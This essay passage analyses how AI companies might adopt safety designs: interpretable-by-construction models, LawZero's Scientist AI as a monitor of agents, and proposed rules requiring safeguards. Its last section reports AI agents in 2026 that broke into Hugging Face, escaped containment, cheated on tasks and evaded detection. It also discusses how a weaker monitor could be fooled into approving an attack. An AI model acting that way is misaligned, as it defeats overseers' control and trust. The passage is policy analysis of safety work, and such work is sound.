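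### Models that are interpretable by construction

Sparse autoencoders try to explain a model after a company has trained it, and the explanation is only approximate. Guide Labs, based in San Francisco, makes the explanation part of the calculation. In February 2026 it released Steerling-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Before choosing each token, the model expresses its internal state mostly as a combination of about 33,000 concepts that people have labelled and about 100,000 that it found during training. The score for each possible token is then a sum:

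score = (strength of each concept × that concept's weight for the token, added up) + a remainder

Suppose "criminal law" contributes 3.0 to the score for "guilty", "negative tone" contributes 0.5, and the remainder contributes 0.2. The total is 3.7, and a user can lower it to 0.7 by switching off "criminal law". With an ordinary model, nobody can read the reasons for a choice directly from the calculation.

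The sum explains only the final step. An ordinary network still determines how strongly each concept applies, and people have to interpret the concepts the model learned on its own. Guide Labs reported results similar to those of models trained on two to seven times as much text, but results from an 8-billion-weight model are weak evidence of what the method would cost at the scale of Claude or GPT.

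OpenAI has tried a more thorough version. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues there published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, for which they trained small models with nearly all their weights set to zero. They could then trace a whole calculation, such as how a model matches a closing quotation mark to the single or double one that opened the text. Interpretable models therefore have supporters inside a frontier company, but those researchers found that their models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability, which no company would accept for its main product.

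### Adding a guard or replacing the model

Scientist AI could serve as a guard for existing agents or replace the models that run them, and the two uses would cost a company very different amounts. A guard leaves the main product unchanged. Anthropic and OpenAI already run separate systems that monitor for dangerous requests or actions, so they would know where to put it. They could try it on a small share of traffic and remove it if it failed.

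The compute needed to run Scientist AI as a guard depends on whether it answers at once or first writes several possible explanations and averages over them. If an agent writes 1,000 tokens for each action and a guard of the same size writes ten explanations of 500 tokens, the guard writes five times as much as the agent. If a quick check selected only 2 per cent of actions for this treatment, the extra writing would be about 10 per cent of the agent's output.

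Companies rely on training agents by rewarding them for finishing tasks. Replacing the main model with the predictor would mean giving up this method, because consequence invariance rules out rewards based on the effects of the predictor's outputs. LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but customers who pay for an agent want finished work as well as accurate predictions. LawZero would have separate, auditable code take the actions and the predictor check them, but it is still researching how to do this safely.

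Bengio told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that the training objective was one of only a few things that would have to change, so a company might hope to convert a model it already has. But the safety case applies to a predictor trained from random weights. If the existing model had already picked up unwanted goals, the argument would not show that further training removed them. Conversion would be cheaper and may produce a useful guard, but it would not come with the guarantee that distinguishes LawZero's guard from others.

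The table gives the position in December 2026. The entries on cost and benefit are forecasts, apart from OpenAI's measurement.

| Condition | Scientist AI as a guard | Scientist AI as the main model | ARIA's proof tools | Models interpretable by construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private benefit | Yes, if it beats existing monitors | Small for companies that sell agents | Yes, fewer security flaws | Yes, easier auditing |
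| Low safety cost | Possibly | No | For small components | No in OpenAI's version, unknown at scale in Guide Labs' |
| Compatibility | Yes | Poor | Yes, one component at a time | Poor, because of retraining |
| Free usable code | Not for the whole system | Not for the whole system | Yes, as ARIA releases it | Yes, from Guide Labs |
| Few gatekeepers | Yes | Yes | No, many software makers | Yes |
| Inside champion | None known | None known | None known at AI companies | Yes, researchers at OpenAI |
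| Trigger event | The agent incidents of 2026 | The agent incidents of 2026 | AI-assisted hacking | No |
| Mandate | Proposed | No | No | No |

LawZero's lack of a known champion inside the frontier companies may be partly Bengio's own choice. In an October 2026 open letter in the newsletter Transformer, Bengio (2026) urged employees who put safety first to leave those companies. Some of them might join LawZero and speed up its work. But WhatsApp adopted the Signal protocol because one of its founders wanted it, and each resignation leaves fewer people to argue for Scientist AI inside the companies that will decide whether to adopt it.

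### Whether a guard from outside can keep up

Critics doubt that the design will work as well in practice as in theory, and expect that even if it does, it will arrive too late. Matching frontier models takes enormous computing power, and those models keep improving. Bengio said in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk published by FAR.AI, that his group builds on the leading open models, which suits research but leaves the group behind the best closed models. A guard that understands less about computer security than the agent it watches may approve an attack because it can't tell what the code does.

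LawZero does not have to win that race if companies train the guard themselves. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor could, in principle, keep all the abilities of an ordinary language model with the same architecture, data and computing power, though they have not tested this. A frontier company has all three. LawZero would then only need to show that the method works on a smaller model, and the company would repeat it at full size, as IBM and Red Hat rebuilt StackGuard. But a result on a small model would not show that the method works at the frontier, and someone at the company would have to want to test it there.

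The historical conditions suggest that a frontier company is more likely to build its own guard using some of LawZero's ideas than to run LawZero's model, and much less likely to replace its main model than to do either. A company would be considerably more likely to build such a guard if a published test showed Scientist AI catching harmful actions that existing monitors missed, at similar cost.

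### How rules could create demand

Supporters reply that a working alternative will matter most once governments or the companies themselves require safeguards. Such requirements looked more plausible in late 2026 than a year earlier. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped containment that year to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on a joint standards body, and the European Commission's president planned to invite the largest AI companies to talks about the pace of development.

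Two proposals followed in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing, and for governments to have the power to block risky training. Under his proposal, companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

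The OpenAI proposal would do more for a design like Scientist AI, because it would require companies to have a safeguard before moving ahead. Suppose a guard costs a company 3 and brings it a benefit of 1, so the company does not adopt it. If the company needs an adequate safeguard before it can release a model worth 10, the guard becomes worth 11. But if the company's own monitor costs 2 and also satisfies the rule, the company will use that instead. Requiring safeguards creates demand for the cheapest one that counts as adequate, so an outsider with a safer but more expensive design also has to influence what "adequate" means.

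Amodei's proposal mostly requires tests, which companies already accept from outsiders. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be long enough to try out a new guard but probably too short to retrain a frontier model by a different method. Neither proposal is law or names a specific design. Donald Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" in September, and his adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

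If governments pass such rules in the next few years, they will most likely start by requiring testing and monitoring, because companies already do both and regulators can check them. Those requirements would help Scientist AI when used as a guard and, to a lesser extent, interpretable models, which are easier to audit. ARIA's tools depend least on AI regulation, because companies that make firewalls or phones want fewer security flaws anyway. Governments are very unlikely to make companies replace their main models with non-agentic ones before somebody has built one that works.
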